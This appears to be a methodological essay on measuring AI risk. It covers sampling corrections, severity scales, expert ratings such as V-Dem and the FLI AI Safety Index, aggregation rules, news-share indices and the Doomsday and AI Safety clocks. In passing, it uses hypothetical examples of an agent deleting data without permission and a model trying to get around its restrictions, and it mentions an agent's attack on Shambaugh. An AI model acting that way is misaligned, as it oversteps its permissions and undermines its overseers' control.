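Reports outside the sample keep the model's code. Here the chance of being sampled is 500 in 10,000, or 0.05, so each human correction counts 20 times. A false alarm in the sample gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05, or −19. This value is meaningful only in the total, where it cancels the 19 unchecked false alarms that the sampled one represents. In the sample, the model flagged 32 reports and people flagged 24, so the corrected total is 600 − 20 × 8, which is again 440.

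The precision depends on the size of the sample and on how often the model and the people disagree. Suppose that among the 500 reports they both flag 20, the model alone flags 12 and the people alone flag 4. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, assuming the same rates in samples of other sizes:

| Reports coded by people | People's codes alone | With the model's codes and the correction |
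|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.2 points | ±3.5 points |
| 500 | ±1.8 points | ±1.5 points |
| 2,000 | ±0.8 points | ±0.7 points |

With 500 human codes, the true rate could be between about 2.9% and 5.9%. The 10,000 model codes narrow this range only slightly, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the few cases where the model's codes differ from the human codes. Trends are even harder to measure. If the monitor draws a new sample of 500 each month, the margin of error for the difference between two months is about 2.2 points, so it could easily miss a real rise from 4.4% to 6%.

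Choosing the reports better would reduce the margin of error more than modestly increasing their number. The monitor could draw 125 of the 500 from the reports the model flagged and 375 from the rest, then weight each group by its share of all reports. With the error rates above, the margin would fall to about ±1 point.

Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Analyses that used only 100 human codes produced false findings about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for those that mixed human and model codes without a correction. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning reduced false findings to the expected level, but the share of real effects that went undetected rose by up to 60 percentage points. For a warning system, missing a real rise may be worse than reporting a false one.

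The correction applies only to the reports from which the monitor drew the sample, so the monitor needs a new sample whenever the mix of news or the coder changes. The correction also assumes that the human codes are right, which is doubtful for judgements such as severity, on which MIT's two experts often disagreed.

Some reports have no single right code. *Observational Equivalence* proposes accounting for them by publishing the rate as a range. If 4% of reports clearly describe incidents and another 2% could reasonably be coded either way, the monitor would publish a rate of 4% to 6%. The attack on Shambaugh would fall in the ambiguous 2% for any category that requires the agent to have acted on its own.

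## Putting severity and expert judgement on a scale

A code such as "threat" or "hazard" records the kind of event, but not how much it matters. To turn the code into a score, somebody has to decide how bad a threat is compared with an attack, or how much lost money is as bad as an injury. Well-informed people disagree about these questions, so coding more reports won't settle them.

### A fixed value for each type of event

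Researchers argued for years about how to turn the event types in WEIS, the early conflict dataset, into a continuous measure of how friendly or hostile two countries were. In *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data*, Goldstein (1992) used a small panel of international relations faculty to score each type on a scale from −10 for the most hostile acts to +10 for the most cooperative. *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data* lists a military attack at −10 and a grant of military aid at +8.3.

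The panel sets the values only once, so they can't drift with the tone of news coverage, and anyone who has the codes can recalculate the scores. But there is little evidence that these particular values are right. When Goldstein repeated several earlier studies of whether great powers return each other's hostility and cooperation, the new scale slightly increased the statistical significance of the results, but many other sets of values might have done as well.

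CAMEO, the coding scheme that succeeded WEIS, distinguishes more types of event, so its makers moved Goldstein's values up or down a little to make room for them. Parus Analytics' *Draft 0.5B1 of a CAMEO scale* responds to the objection that this is arbitrary and that a large survey of experts from many countries would be better. Another project had tried such a survey about five years earlier, and the estimates "never converged", which suggests that a small panel can agree partly because its members have similar backgrounds. The draft also reports that small changes in the values hardly affect results, and CAMEO's makers admit in it that they don't like scaled event data in general.

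Even perfect values would miss differences between events of the same type. GDELT gives a riot of ten people the same Goldstein value as a riot of ten thousand. If an AI monitor gave −6 to every case in which an agent deleted data without permission, erasing a folder of test files would score the same as erasing a hospital's records. Averaging over many cases doesn't fix this, because the mix of cases can change. If companies gave agents access to more important systems, the typical deletion would become more harmful while its score stayed at −6.

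A single scale from bad to good also forces the panel to score an event as one or the other, even when it is both. If a company finds that a model has tried to get around its restrictions and withdraws the model, the event is bad news about the model and good news about the company's controls, and a score near zero would hide both.

### Rating the harm of each event

MIT's AI Incident Tracker rates each incident separately, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm. The scale comes from a taxonomy of AI harms by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Initiative added quantifiable criteria to make the ratings more objective. The two deletions would get different ratings on this scale if the reports gave enough detail. But this method requires a new judgement for every incident, and MIT's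 two human reviewers often disagreed about severity.

Numerical thresholds make severity easier to judge, because coders can agree on a number of deaths more readily than on the meaning of "serious". They also create an exchange rate between types of harm. If level 4 began at one death for physical harm and at $10 million for financial loss, anyone who treated the two 4s as equal would be valuing a life at $10 million. The designer of a scale may have good reasons for such a rate, but should make it explicit.

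The scale is ordinal, which means that its levels have an order but no known distance between them. A 4 is worse than a 2, but it need not be twice as bad. Adding ratings treats every step as equally large, and this can put incidents in the wrong order:

| | Incident A | Incident B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the ten types of harm | Three 3s and seven 1s | One 5 and nine 1s |
| Sum of the ratings | 16 | 14 |
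| Sum if the five levels are worth 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Highest rating | 3 | 5 |

The plain sum ranks three moderate harms above a catastrophe. The other set of values reverses the ranking and fits the words "negligible" and "catastrophic" at least as well. Without evidence about the size of the steps between ratings, a monitor should use only results that depend only on the order of the ratings, such as the highest rating or the number of incidents rated 4 or above.

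The MIT AI Risk Initiative's own published findings mostly stay within this limit. It reports that only one incident is rated above 1 for direct environmental damage, and that the share of toxic and malicious content incidents rated negligible has fallen over the past seven years. Neither finding requires adding ratings together. But the fall in negligible ratings doesn't show that such content has become more harmful, because contributors may have stopped submitting trivial cases once they were no longer news.

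### How V-Dem compares strict and lenient experts

Researchers sometimes want to score conditions rather than events. V-Dem, the democracy project in Gothenburg, asks experts how far each country respected freedom from political killings in a given year. The answers run from 0, where the state kills opponents systematically and top leaders typically approve, to 4, where such killings don't happen. A 2 means "somewhat respected" and a 3 means "mostly respected". Governments hide these killings, so nobody can look up the answer, and one expert may say "somewhat" where another would say "mostly".

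About five V-Dem experts separately rate each country for each year. According to V-Dem, about 85% of its experts are academics, and about two thirds are nationals or residents of the country they rate. Many other projects would publish the average of these ratings. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains why V-Dem doesn't and what it does instead.

The model assumes that each country has a true level of freedom from political killings on a continuous scale. An expert perceives this level with some error, and then compares the perception with personal thresholds that separate a 1 from a 2, a 2 from a 3, and so on. The chance that an expert gives a particular rating is:

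chance of the rating = F((upper threshold − true level) / typical error) − F((lower threshold − true level) / typical error)

F(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The two thresholds are the limits between which this expert gives this rating. The thresholds and the typical error differ from expert to expert, and the model estimates them together with the true levels.

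Suppose that Anna and Ben both perceive a country at 0.8 on the underlying scale, but Ben is stricter:

| | Gives a 2 from | Gives a 3 from | Gives a 4 from | Rating for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Anna and Ben mean the same thing but give different ratings, 3 and 2. The average is 2.5, and if someone with Ben's standards replaced Anna the next year, it would fall to 2 although nothing in the country had changed. If both raters' thresholds are known and neither makes an error, the two ratings are compatible. Anna's 3 puts the country between 0.5 and 1.5 and Ben's 2 puts it between 0 and 1, so it must lie between 0.5 and 1. If both had answered 3, it would have to lie between 1 and 1.5.

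The larger an expert's typical error, the less her ratings count. If the true level is 0.8 and Anna's typical error is 0.5, she has a 64% chance of giving a 3. If her typical error is 2, the chance is only 20%, and her ratings depend so little on the country that the model gives them little weight. The model estimates an expert's reliability from how closely her ratings follow those of other experts on the same cases. This is generally sensible, but the only expert who knows about hidden killings will look unreliable.

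Thresholds are hard to estimate because most experts rate only one country. If all five experts on a country are strict, their ratings look the same as those of five lenient experts on a worse country. V-Dem uses two kinds of additional ratings to tell these cases apart:

- **Experts who code several countries.** Someone who rates both Ghana and Kenya applies the same standards to both, which links the two groups of experts.
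- **Anchoring vignettes.** These are short descriptions of invented countries. Everyone who rates a vignette reads the same facts, so differences in the ratings reveal differences in standards.

The model produces a range of plausible values for each country and year. V-Dem publishes the median with an interval that has a 68% probability of containing the true value, if the model is right. To build an index from several components, V-Dem draws 900 sets of plausible values and calculates the index for each one. This includes the components' uncertainty in the index, which a formula applied only to the medians would leave out.

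V-Dem tells users it is confident that measurement error doesn't explain the difference between two estimates if their intervals do not overlap. That is slightly too confident for 68% intervals. If two equally wide intervals only just fail to overlap, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, error alone would produce a difference between the estimates at least that large about 16% of the time.

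Pemstein and colleagues also tried assuming that each year resembles the one before, a common way of reducing noise. In the data on Germany, the better post-war scores then raised the scores for the Holocaust years, which every expert had put in the lowest category, so V-Dem abandoned the approach. An AI monitor that smoothed its series could similarly understate a sudden disaster, the kind of event it is most important to detect.

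### Whether experts' standards drift with the news

V-Dem's model corrects for experts who are stricter than their colleagues. It can't correct for all of them becoming stricter together, because it holds each expert's thresholds fixed from year to year. If every expert raised every threshold by 0.3, the ratings would look the same as if every country had declined by 0.3.

Several expert-based indices show that democracy has declined around the world, but this finding is disputed. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) looked instead at indicators that require little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. To explain the difference, they suggested that alarming news about democracy may have made experts more pessimistic, or that leaders may have turned to subtler methods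 of undermining democracy that objective indicators miss. They did not rule out a large decline through such methods, but argued that the existing evidence did not establish one.

A group led by Carl Henrik Knutsen (2024), which included V-Dem researchers, argued in a reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, that objective indicators cover only part of democracy and also depend on judgement, for example about what to count. They found little evidence that experts had become more biased over time. In another reply, Michael Miller (2024) argued that the objective approach works especially badly within democracies. A government that takes over the courts and the broadcasters may still hold elections on time and sometimes lose them.

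The replies seem right that Little and Meng's indicators could miss a real decline. A count of lost elections responds late, if at all, to pressure on judges and journalists. But Little and Meng are right that agreement among experts can't rule out a shared drift in their standards, since the experts all read much the same news. Giving experts the same vignettes every few years would provide better evidence. If they rated an unchanged description more harshly in 2026 than in 2020, their standards would have moved.

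A panel that scores AI incidents could run this check with little extra work by mixing old incidents, without their dates, into each new batch. If ten incidents from 2025 had an average severity of 4.0 when the panel first scored them and 4.6 a year later, most of a 0.7-point rise in the severity of new incidents over the same year would probably reflect stricter scoring by the experts. The old incidents should be obscure, because experts would recognise a well-known one, such as the attack on Shambaugh, even without its date.

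### Grading the AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the most prominent uses of expert scoring in AI. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

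The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside specialists in AI safety and governance then gave each company a letter grade for each domain they reviewed. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

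Seven reviewers is more than V-Dem usually has for a country, so the size of the panel isn't the main weakness. The index lacks the adjustments that V-Dem makes for differences between experts:

- **Strictness.** The institute averages the grades as they stand, and not every reviewer graded every domain. Existential safety had the lowest grades, but it may also have had the strictest reviewers. Comparisons between companies within one domain are safer, as long as the same people graded all of them.
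- **Weights.** Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain. Two reviewers who agree on every fact can therefore give different grades, and a reader can't tell why.
- **Uncertainty.** The index has no intervals. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate any.

These gaps matter most for small changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition of the index to a C. A C+ is worth 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by about 0.02. It would have kept the C+ if its average in one of the six domains had been about 0.12 higher. The panel gained a member, Robert Trager, between the two editions. If six reviewers gave a company an average of 2.0 and a new, stricter reviewer gave it 1.0, the average would fall to 1.86. The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, on major safety incidents and on military use, so a company could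 get a lower grade there without changing its behaviour.

Large gaps between scores are much more trustworthy than small ones. No plausible difference in strictness would bring Mistral's 0.33 level with Anthropic's score. But the grades partly reflect what companies disclose, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't always distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice, or verify what companies report about themselves.

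The overall grade weights its six domains equally, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing counts as much as its D+ for existential safety. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could have excellent safeguards and still reject that policy, so the endorsement indicator partly measures agreement with a political position.

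The index is better than V-Dem in that it publishes the evidence its reviewers received, so a reader who doubts a grade can at least check the facts behind it. Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, points out that V-Dem's experts don't record the factual basis for their scores, and proposes having language models supply sourced background information for the experts to check.

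### Scoring Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining was due to begin in November and will now begin in January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

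Most of the scales can't score this event. Nobody was harmed, so MIT's scale doesn't apply, and the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards don't cover it. A monitor that scores only harm can't record good news. A program that scored the tone of headlines might even count the delay as a rise in risk, because "over safety concerns" sounds alarming.

If a Goldstein-style scale included a type called "developer delays training", with a value on the side of lower risk, a six-week delay would get the same value as a two-year one, whether or not other research continued. The value would also go out of date as the pace of progress changed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress on such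 tasks as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

Experts would disagree about the size of the effect, and only partly because some are stricter than others. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Much of the gap arises because smaller-scale research continues during the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei expects this research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

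Amodei's "substantial" is mainly about how much the delay hurts Anthropic, while Lifland's estimate is about when dangerous capabilities arrive. V-Dem's model would treat the two as noisy or differently calibrated ratings of a single true level and estimate a value in between, which would be meaningless here. The codebook needs a separate question for each.

On timing, the announcement should score close to zero, in the direction of lower risk. If one point stood for a month's delay in dangerous capabilities, it would score about 0.1. A coder who counted the full six weeks as delay would give it 1.4, which is 14 to 21 times too high by Lifland's estimate. That estimate comes from the model of one group, which favours a much longer pause, so a monitor should publish a range. But even if the true delay were a week, the score would be only about 0.2.

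The score's sign is also less certain than it looks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful rivals get ahead. Another wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay changed little and the right score is nearer zero. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which doesn't suggest investors thought the delay very costly, though they may have had other reasons to buy.

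Safeguards need their own score. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and six weeks of their work could reduce risk more than the lost days of training do. But most of this work was only planned when it was announced. A careful coder would record it as announced, leave its effect unscored, and revisit it when Anthropic or its outside evaluators can show what has improved.

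The essay also contained a promise that got less attention. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid AI progress the group forecasts would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The waiting period could therefore deserve several times the score of the delay that made the headlines, but only if Anthropic makes it permanent.

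## Combining scored events into one index

Once a monitor has scored a month's events, it needs a rule to combine the scores into one number. The choice of rule can determine whether risk appears to rise or fall.

Suppose a monitor rates severity from 1 to 5. In March it records twenty events of severity 1 and one of severity 5. In April it records sixty events of severity 1 and nothing worse.

| Rule | March | April | Apparent trend |
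|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ratings | 25 | 60 | Up |
| Mean rating | 1.19 | 1.00 | Down |
| Highest rating | 5 | 1 | Down |
| Sum, if each step means ten times the harm | 10,020 | 60 | Down |

In the last row, a 1 stands for one unit of harm, a 2 for ten and a 5 for 10,000. The two months come out equal if each step multiplies the harm by about 2.5, because 20 + 2.5⁴ is roughly 60. If the steps are larger than that, as they surely are on a scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic", April was the better month.

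A plain sum also grows whenever the monitor finds more reports, and it can miss the size of a single event. TIME magazine cites an estimate that, after an update in late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. If a monitor recorded this as one incident, it would add no more to the count than a single fake picture would.

The mean severity can fall even when total harm rises. If March had contained forty more events of severity 1, its mean would have fallen from 1.19 to 1.07, although those events would have added harm. The mean is useful for describing the typical recorded event, but it is a poor measure of total risk.

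The highest rating reflects only the worst event. It also tends to rise with the number of events, even if the events are no more dangerous. If every event has a 1% chance of being rated 5, a month with 21 events has a 19% chance of containing at least one 5, and a month with 60 has a 45% chance.

The harm-weighted sum comes closest to what most people mean by total harm, but it depends almost entirely on one judgement. If a second coder gave March's worst event a 4, the total would fall from 10,020 to 1,020. MIT's two reviewers often disagreed about severity, so a tenfold error is quite possible. A monitor can avoid much of the problem by publishing the number of events at each severity level, so readers can apply their own weights and see how much the trend depends on them.

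### When one component may offset another

Many indices combine components, such as capability and safeguards, rather than single events. If the index is a sum or a mean, a good score on one component offsets a bad score on another. Munck and Verkuilen advised the makers of democracy indices to base the rule for combining components on a theory of how the components relate, and the same advice applies to indices of AI risk.

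IMD's clock tracks three dimensions: sophistication (how well AI reasons), autonomy (how far it works without people) and execution (how far it can act on the world). IMD explains that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous system poses a limited risk if it cannot carry out its plans. Two invented systems, scored from 0 to 10, show what this implies for the arithmetic:

| | Sophistication | Autonomy | Execution | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
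|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| System B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |

The arithmetic mean ranks System A as more dangerous than System B, although System A can barely act. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, and the minimum both rank System B as more dangerous. If IMD is right about how the dimensions interact, the arithmetic mean is the wrong rule. The United Nations made a similar change to its Human Development Index in 2010, replacing an arithmetic mean of health, education and income with a geometric one.

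Separate dangers need another rule, because each can cause a disaster without the others. An index that averages them can show lower risk after a new danger is discovered. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% from engineered viruses and 1% from cyberattacks, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one is 10.9%, but the mean is 5.5%. If a third independent danger appears, also with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 11.8%, while the mean falls to 4%.

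Letting a good score on one component offset a bad score on another is reasonable in two situations. The first is when both components measure the same thing in the same unit. In a total of deaths, for example, 50 fewer from self-driving cars can cancel 50 more from medical software. The second is when one component reduces the effect of the other. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking offsets some of the risk from a model's hacking skill, but not the risk from a chatbot that encourages suicide. The Future of Life Institute's overall grade lets good information sharing make up for weak existential safety, and neither justification seems to apply.

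### The uncertainty inside a combined score

A combined score also looks more exact than its parts. Polity's democracy score, for example, is a whole number without a margin of error. In *Democracy as a Latent Variable* (2008), Shawn Treier and Simon Jackman examined how much error that number contains.

Like V-Dem, Treier and Jackman used a statistical model that produces a range of plausible values for each country and year. Their model estimated how strongly each of Polity's component codes indicates democracy, instead of using the official points. They found considerable measurement error, which affected the results of studies that used democracy to explain something else. They concluded that many researchers had been too optimistic about the scale's precision.

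In the simplest case, where the error is random and the study has one explanatory variable, the effect is easy to calculate:

estimated effect = true effect × (real variation in the score / total variation in the score)

If a quarter of the variation in an AI risk index were noise, researchers testing whether the index precedes real harm would find only three quarters of the true effect. With a small dataset, they might detect no effect and wrongly conclude that the index was useless.

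Treier and Jackman's method estimates error from disagreement among the components, so it can't detect a fault that several components share. It would not by itself have revealed the political violence that Vreeland found in Polity's participation codes. Anyone who publishes an AI index with a margin of error should say which errors the margin covers.

### Dividing by the volume of news

Some economists skip the scoring of events and measure how much of the news concerns a danger. The basic formula of a news-share index is:

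index = constant × (relevant articles / all articles)

The constant scales the index so that it averages 100 over some past period. A reading of 150 means the share is 50% above its average for that period.

The best-known example is the economic policy uncertainty index, which Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis describe in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). For the United States, they searched ten large newspapers for articles with at least one word about the economy, one about uncertainty, and one about policy, such as "Congress" or "Federal Reserve". They divided each newspaper's monthly count by the total number of articles it published that month, put the results on a common scale and averaged them across newspapers.

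Baker, Bloom and Davis also had people read roughly 12,000 articles, following a written guide, and decide which ones actually discussed uncertainty about economic policy. An index built from these decisions had a correlation of 0.86 with the computer-generated index in quarterly data from 1985 to 2012. This is good evidence that the search finds the right kind of article, but weaker evidence about uncertainty itself, because the readers judged what journalists wrote and not whether it was justified.

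Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello (2022) used a similar method for geopolitical risk, which covers wars, terrorism and tension between states. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) reports that 3.3% of articles matched the original index's keywords and that 21% of those matches were false alarms. Among the articles the keyword search rejected, 2.6% were relevant. Because the search rejected almost all articles, this small share made up nearly half of the relevant ones. Out of every 1,000 articles, the search found about 26 relevant ones and missed about 25.

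An index that always misses half of what it should count can still show the right trend, because the scaling constant corrects for any fixed proportion missed. But if that proportion changes as journalists' vocabulary changes, it can distort the trend. Iacoviello and Tong's new version is higher than the keyword index in the 1960s and 1970s, and they suggest that journalists then used expressions the keywords don't cover.

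The new version uses a broad keyword search only as a first filter. It selects 4.6 million of the 8.5 million articles that three American newspapers published between 1960 and 2025. GPT-4o mini then reads the headline and first 2,000 characters of each selected article and gives it a risk score from 0 to 1. The index for a day is the sum of the scores divided by the total number of articles published that day, again with a constant. A long analysis of an imminent war therefore counts for more than a passing mention, but five articles that score 0.2 count as much as one that scores 1.

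Iacoviello and Tong checked the model by scoring 1,050 articles themselves. Their judgments of whether an article contained any geopolitical risk matched the model's 91.6% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.80. The correlation between their scores and the model's stayed between 0.78 and 0.85 in every decade, so the model's accuracy does not seem to depend much on when an article was published. However, the model's scores were about 30% higher on average (0.132 versus 0.101). A constant 30% bias would disappear when they set the index's average to 100.

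They found no geopolitical risk in 42 (13.3%) of the 315 articles to which the model gave a positive score. Nearly three quarters of those 42 had a score of 0.2. The model's instructions made 0.2 both the top of the band for "no mention" of risk and the bottom of the band for minor tensions, and this overlap may have caused some of the disagreement.

The choice of model still matters. On the same 1,050 articles, GPT-4o found some risk in 26% and GPT-5 in 33%, so a monitor that changed models mid-series would show a jump of about a quarter from the switch alone. Iacoviello and Tong call the two shares remarkably similar, which is fair for a comparison of models.

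They also compared the old and new indices with stock prices. A typical rise in the new index went with a fall of 0.13% in weekly stock returns, compared with 0.09% for the keyword version. They attribute the larger fall to less noise in the new index, as the formula for measurement error predicts. But investors read newspapers too, so prices may respond partly to the coverage and not only to the danger it describes.

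Dividing by the total number of articles corrects for growth in the news but not for a surge of interest in one subject, as FiveThirtyEight's figures on Nigerian kidnappings showed. A loss of interest also distorts a subject's share of articles. Suppose a newspaper publishes 3,000 articles a month, 30 of them about AI incidents. If election coverage then reduces the 30 to 20 while the total stays the same, the share falls from 1% to 0.67% even though AI systems did as much harm as before.

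### Counts and shares in the OECD's monitor

The number of AI incidents in the news has grown quickly. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and that the OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026. The total on the front page of the OECD's monitor rose from about 13,664 in late February 2026 to about 19,565 in early December, an average of roughly 640 a month. Some of this increase may be older events, because the OECD has been recoding its archive.

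This growth is compatible with the falling share of AI news that the OECD reports on the same page, as an invented example shows:

| | Earlier month | Later month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and hazards | 900 | 1,350 | +50% |
| All AI events in the news | 30,000 | 60,000 | +100% |
| All events in the news | 3 million | 3 million | None |
| Share of AI events | 3% | 2.25% | −25% |
| Share of all events | 0.03% | 0.045% | +50% |

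The OECD's chart uses AI events as its denominator, which sensibly allows for growing interest in AI. But a fall in the share may only mean that stories about stock prices and new products grew faster than stories about harm. A share of all news would show how prominent AI incidents have become in public life. Neither denominator measures how much people use AI, so usage needs a separate correction.

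The count is also an unweighted sum, so each entry adds one to the total. In OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software labelled nine of 17 entries dated 12 November 2026 as incidents and the other eight as hazards. One incident was a North Korean scheme that used deepfake videos to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency. The hazards included a German company raising $30 million for drone software and a governor of the US Federal Reserve warning that AI could displace workers.

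The Federal Reserve entry confirms that an expert's warning can count as a hazard even when no particular system has done anything. Two other hazard entries concern suspected cheating with smart glasses in South Korean exams, and both mention the exam for tax accountants. Another entry records a lawsuit against AI companies as an incident because the suit cites earlier cyberattacks. If those attacks already have entries, this one counts them again. The OECD's software also records a severity for each event, so the OECD could publish separate totals for hazards, minor incidents and serious incidents.

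An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), breaks the total down by subject rather than severity. It sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. It finds that some themes take up a growing share, some a declining share, and others come and go.

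Separate counts for each type of incident are more informative than a single total, because the mix has changed a great deal and a total cannot show whether scams or car crashes are rising. According to TIME, reports of people using AI maliciously, mostly for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, faster than any other kind. Incidents with deepfake video now outnumber those with self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined, although those three were among the most common before 2023.

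Shares of coverage always add up to 100%, so a theme's share can fall while its count rises. Suppose privacy accounts for 20 of 100 entries in one month and 40 of 300 in a later one. Its share has fallen from 20% to 13%, but the number of privacy incidents has doubled. A regulator who saw only the share might move staff away from a growing problem. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* correctly describes its declining themes as receiving comparatively less coverage, which does not mean they have become safer. A monitor that publishes shares should print the counts next to them.

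### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the American atomic bomb, combines its evidence into the Doomsday Clock without a formula. The clock first appeared in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight standing for the destruction of civilisation. The Bulletin's science and security board reviews the state of the world every year and decides whether to move the hand, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026).

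In January 2026 the board moved the Doomsday Clock four seconds forward, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The news site ITWeb lists the reasons as tension between nuclear powers, climate change, failing international cooperation and the rapid development of AI. Nobody outside the board can tell how many of the four seconds were due to AI. If nuclear tension had eased, the clock might have stayed where it was or moved back, even with the same news about AI.

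The size of a move is also hard to interpret. The hand has been as far as 17 minutes from midnight, in 1991, and moves then were usually a minute or more, so a four-second move would have been too small to notice. Either the danger now changes in much smaller steps, or a second close to midnight represents more danger than a second further away. The second explanation is more plausible, but then readers need to know how much more danger a second represents as the hand gets closer to midnight.

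The Doomsday Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, then moved back to twelve in 1963. Iacoviello and Tong's index rises sharply for the same crisis. Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's co-founder, reasonably argued that the clock should reflect basic changes in the level of continuous danger, not the ups and downs of international politics. By that standard, it was right not to move the clock for a thirteen-day crisis, and the agreements that followed may well have justified moving it back. However, a clock set this way can't warn people of a sudden crisis.

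### The AI Safety Clock

IMD modelled its clock on the Bulletin's, but it covers only uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that works without human oversight and could cause significant harm. IMD (2025) lists the clock's settings for the first year with reasons for each, and IMD's March 2026 announcement gives the latest setting.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Move | Some of the reasons |
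|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Starting point | Better language models, early signs of AI agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | 3 minutes | Progress in agents, growing military ties |
| February 2025 | 24 | 2 minutes | Cheap open models, deregulation in the United States |
| September 2025 | 20 | 4 minutes | GPT-5, agents in large companies, AI weapons |
| March 2026 | 18 | 2 minutes | Four leading models in 25 days, agents in mainstream products, military use |

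In September 2025, IMD described the four-minute move as the largest so far and wrote that the first year's nine minutes highlighted the "accelerating pace of risk escalation". But the hand slowed over time, moving five minutes in the first five months, four in the next seven and two in the six after that. Its pace also fell as a proportion of the time left. IMD may be right that risk was growing faster, but then the minutes don't measure it consistently.

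Outsiders can check most of the facts behind a move of the hand, because IMD names the products, laws and contracts it considered. But they cannot reproduce the result, because IMD publishes no dimension scores, no weights and no rule for combining them. IMD says that good regulation could move the hand back, but does not say how much would cancel one minute of technical progress.

IMD's March announcement about its clock covers advances in AI agents, job cuts at Amazon, a report on the risk of automation to women's jobs, and a factory for humanoid robots. It also includes good news, such as the start of enforcement of the EU's AI law and a model whose outputs users can trace back to its training data. Job losses can be serious without bringing uncontrolled AI any closer, so readers need to know whether they affected the clock. The same announcement could have been used to justify leaving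 the clock at 20 minutes, by someone who gave the good news more weight, or moving it to 15, by someone more worried about military AI.

IMD replies that the clock signals trends and does not predict dates or events. IMD compares predicting uncontrolled general intelligence to betting on a lottery without knowing whether a ticket exists, and says the clock's numbers are meant to prompt discussion. This answers critics who ask what year midnight will come. The reply also seems honest about how little anyone can know. A clock face probably reaches many people who would never read a technical report.

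But the clock's readings show a trend only if IMD applies the same standards each time, and only its staff can check whether they did so in September 2025 and March 2026. A new, more pessimistic assessor could move the hand forward even if little had happened in the previous six months.

Iacoviello and Tong's index is much easier to check. They publish the search terms, the model's instructions and the formula, and scoring the whole archive costs about $450. Another researcher with access to the newspapers and the same model could recalculate every daily value. This allows critics to find mistakes, though it doesn't make newspaper coverage a better guide to danger than expert judgement.

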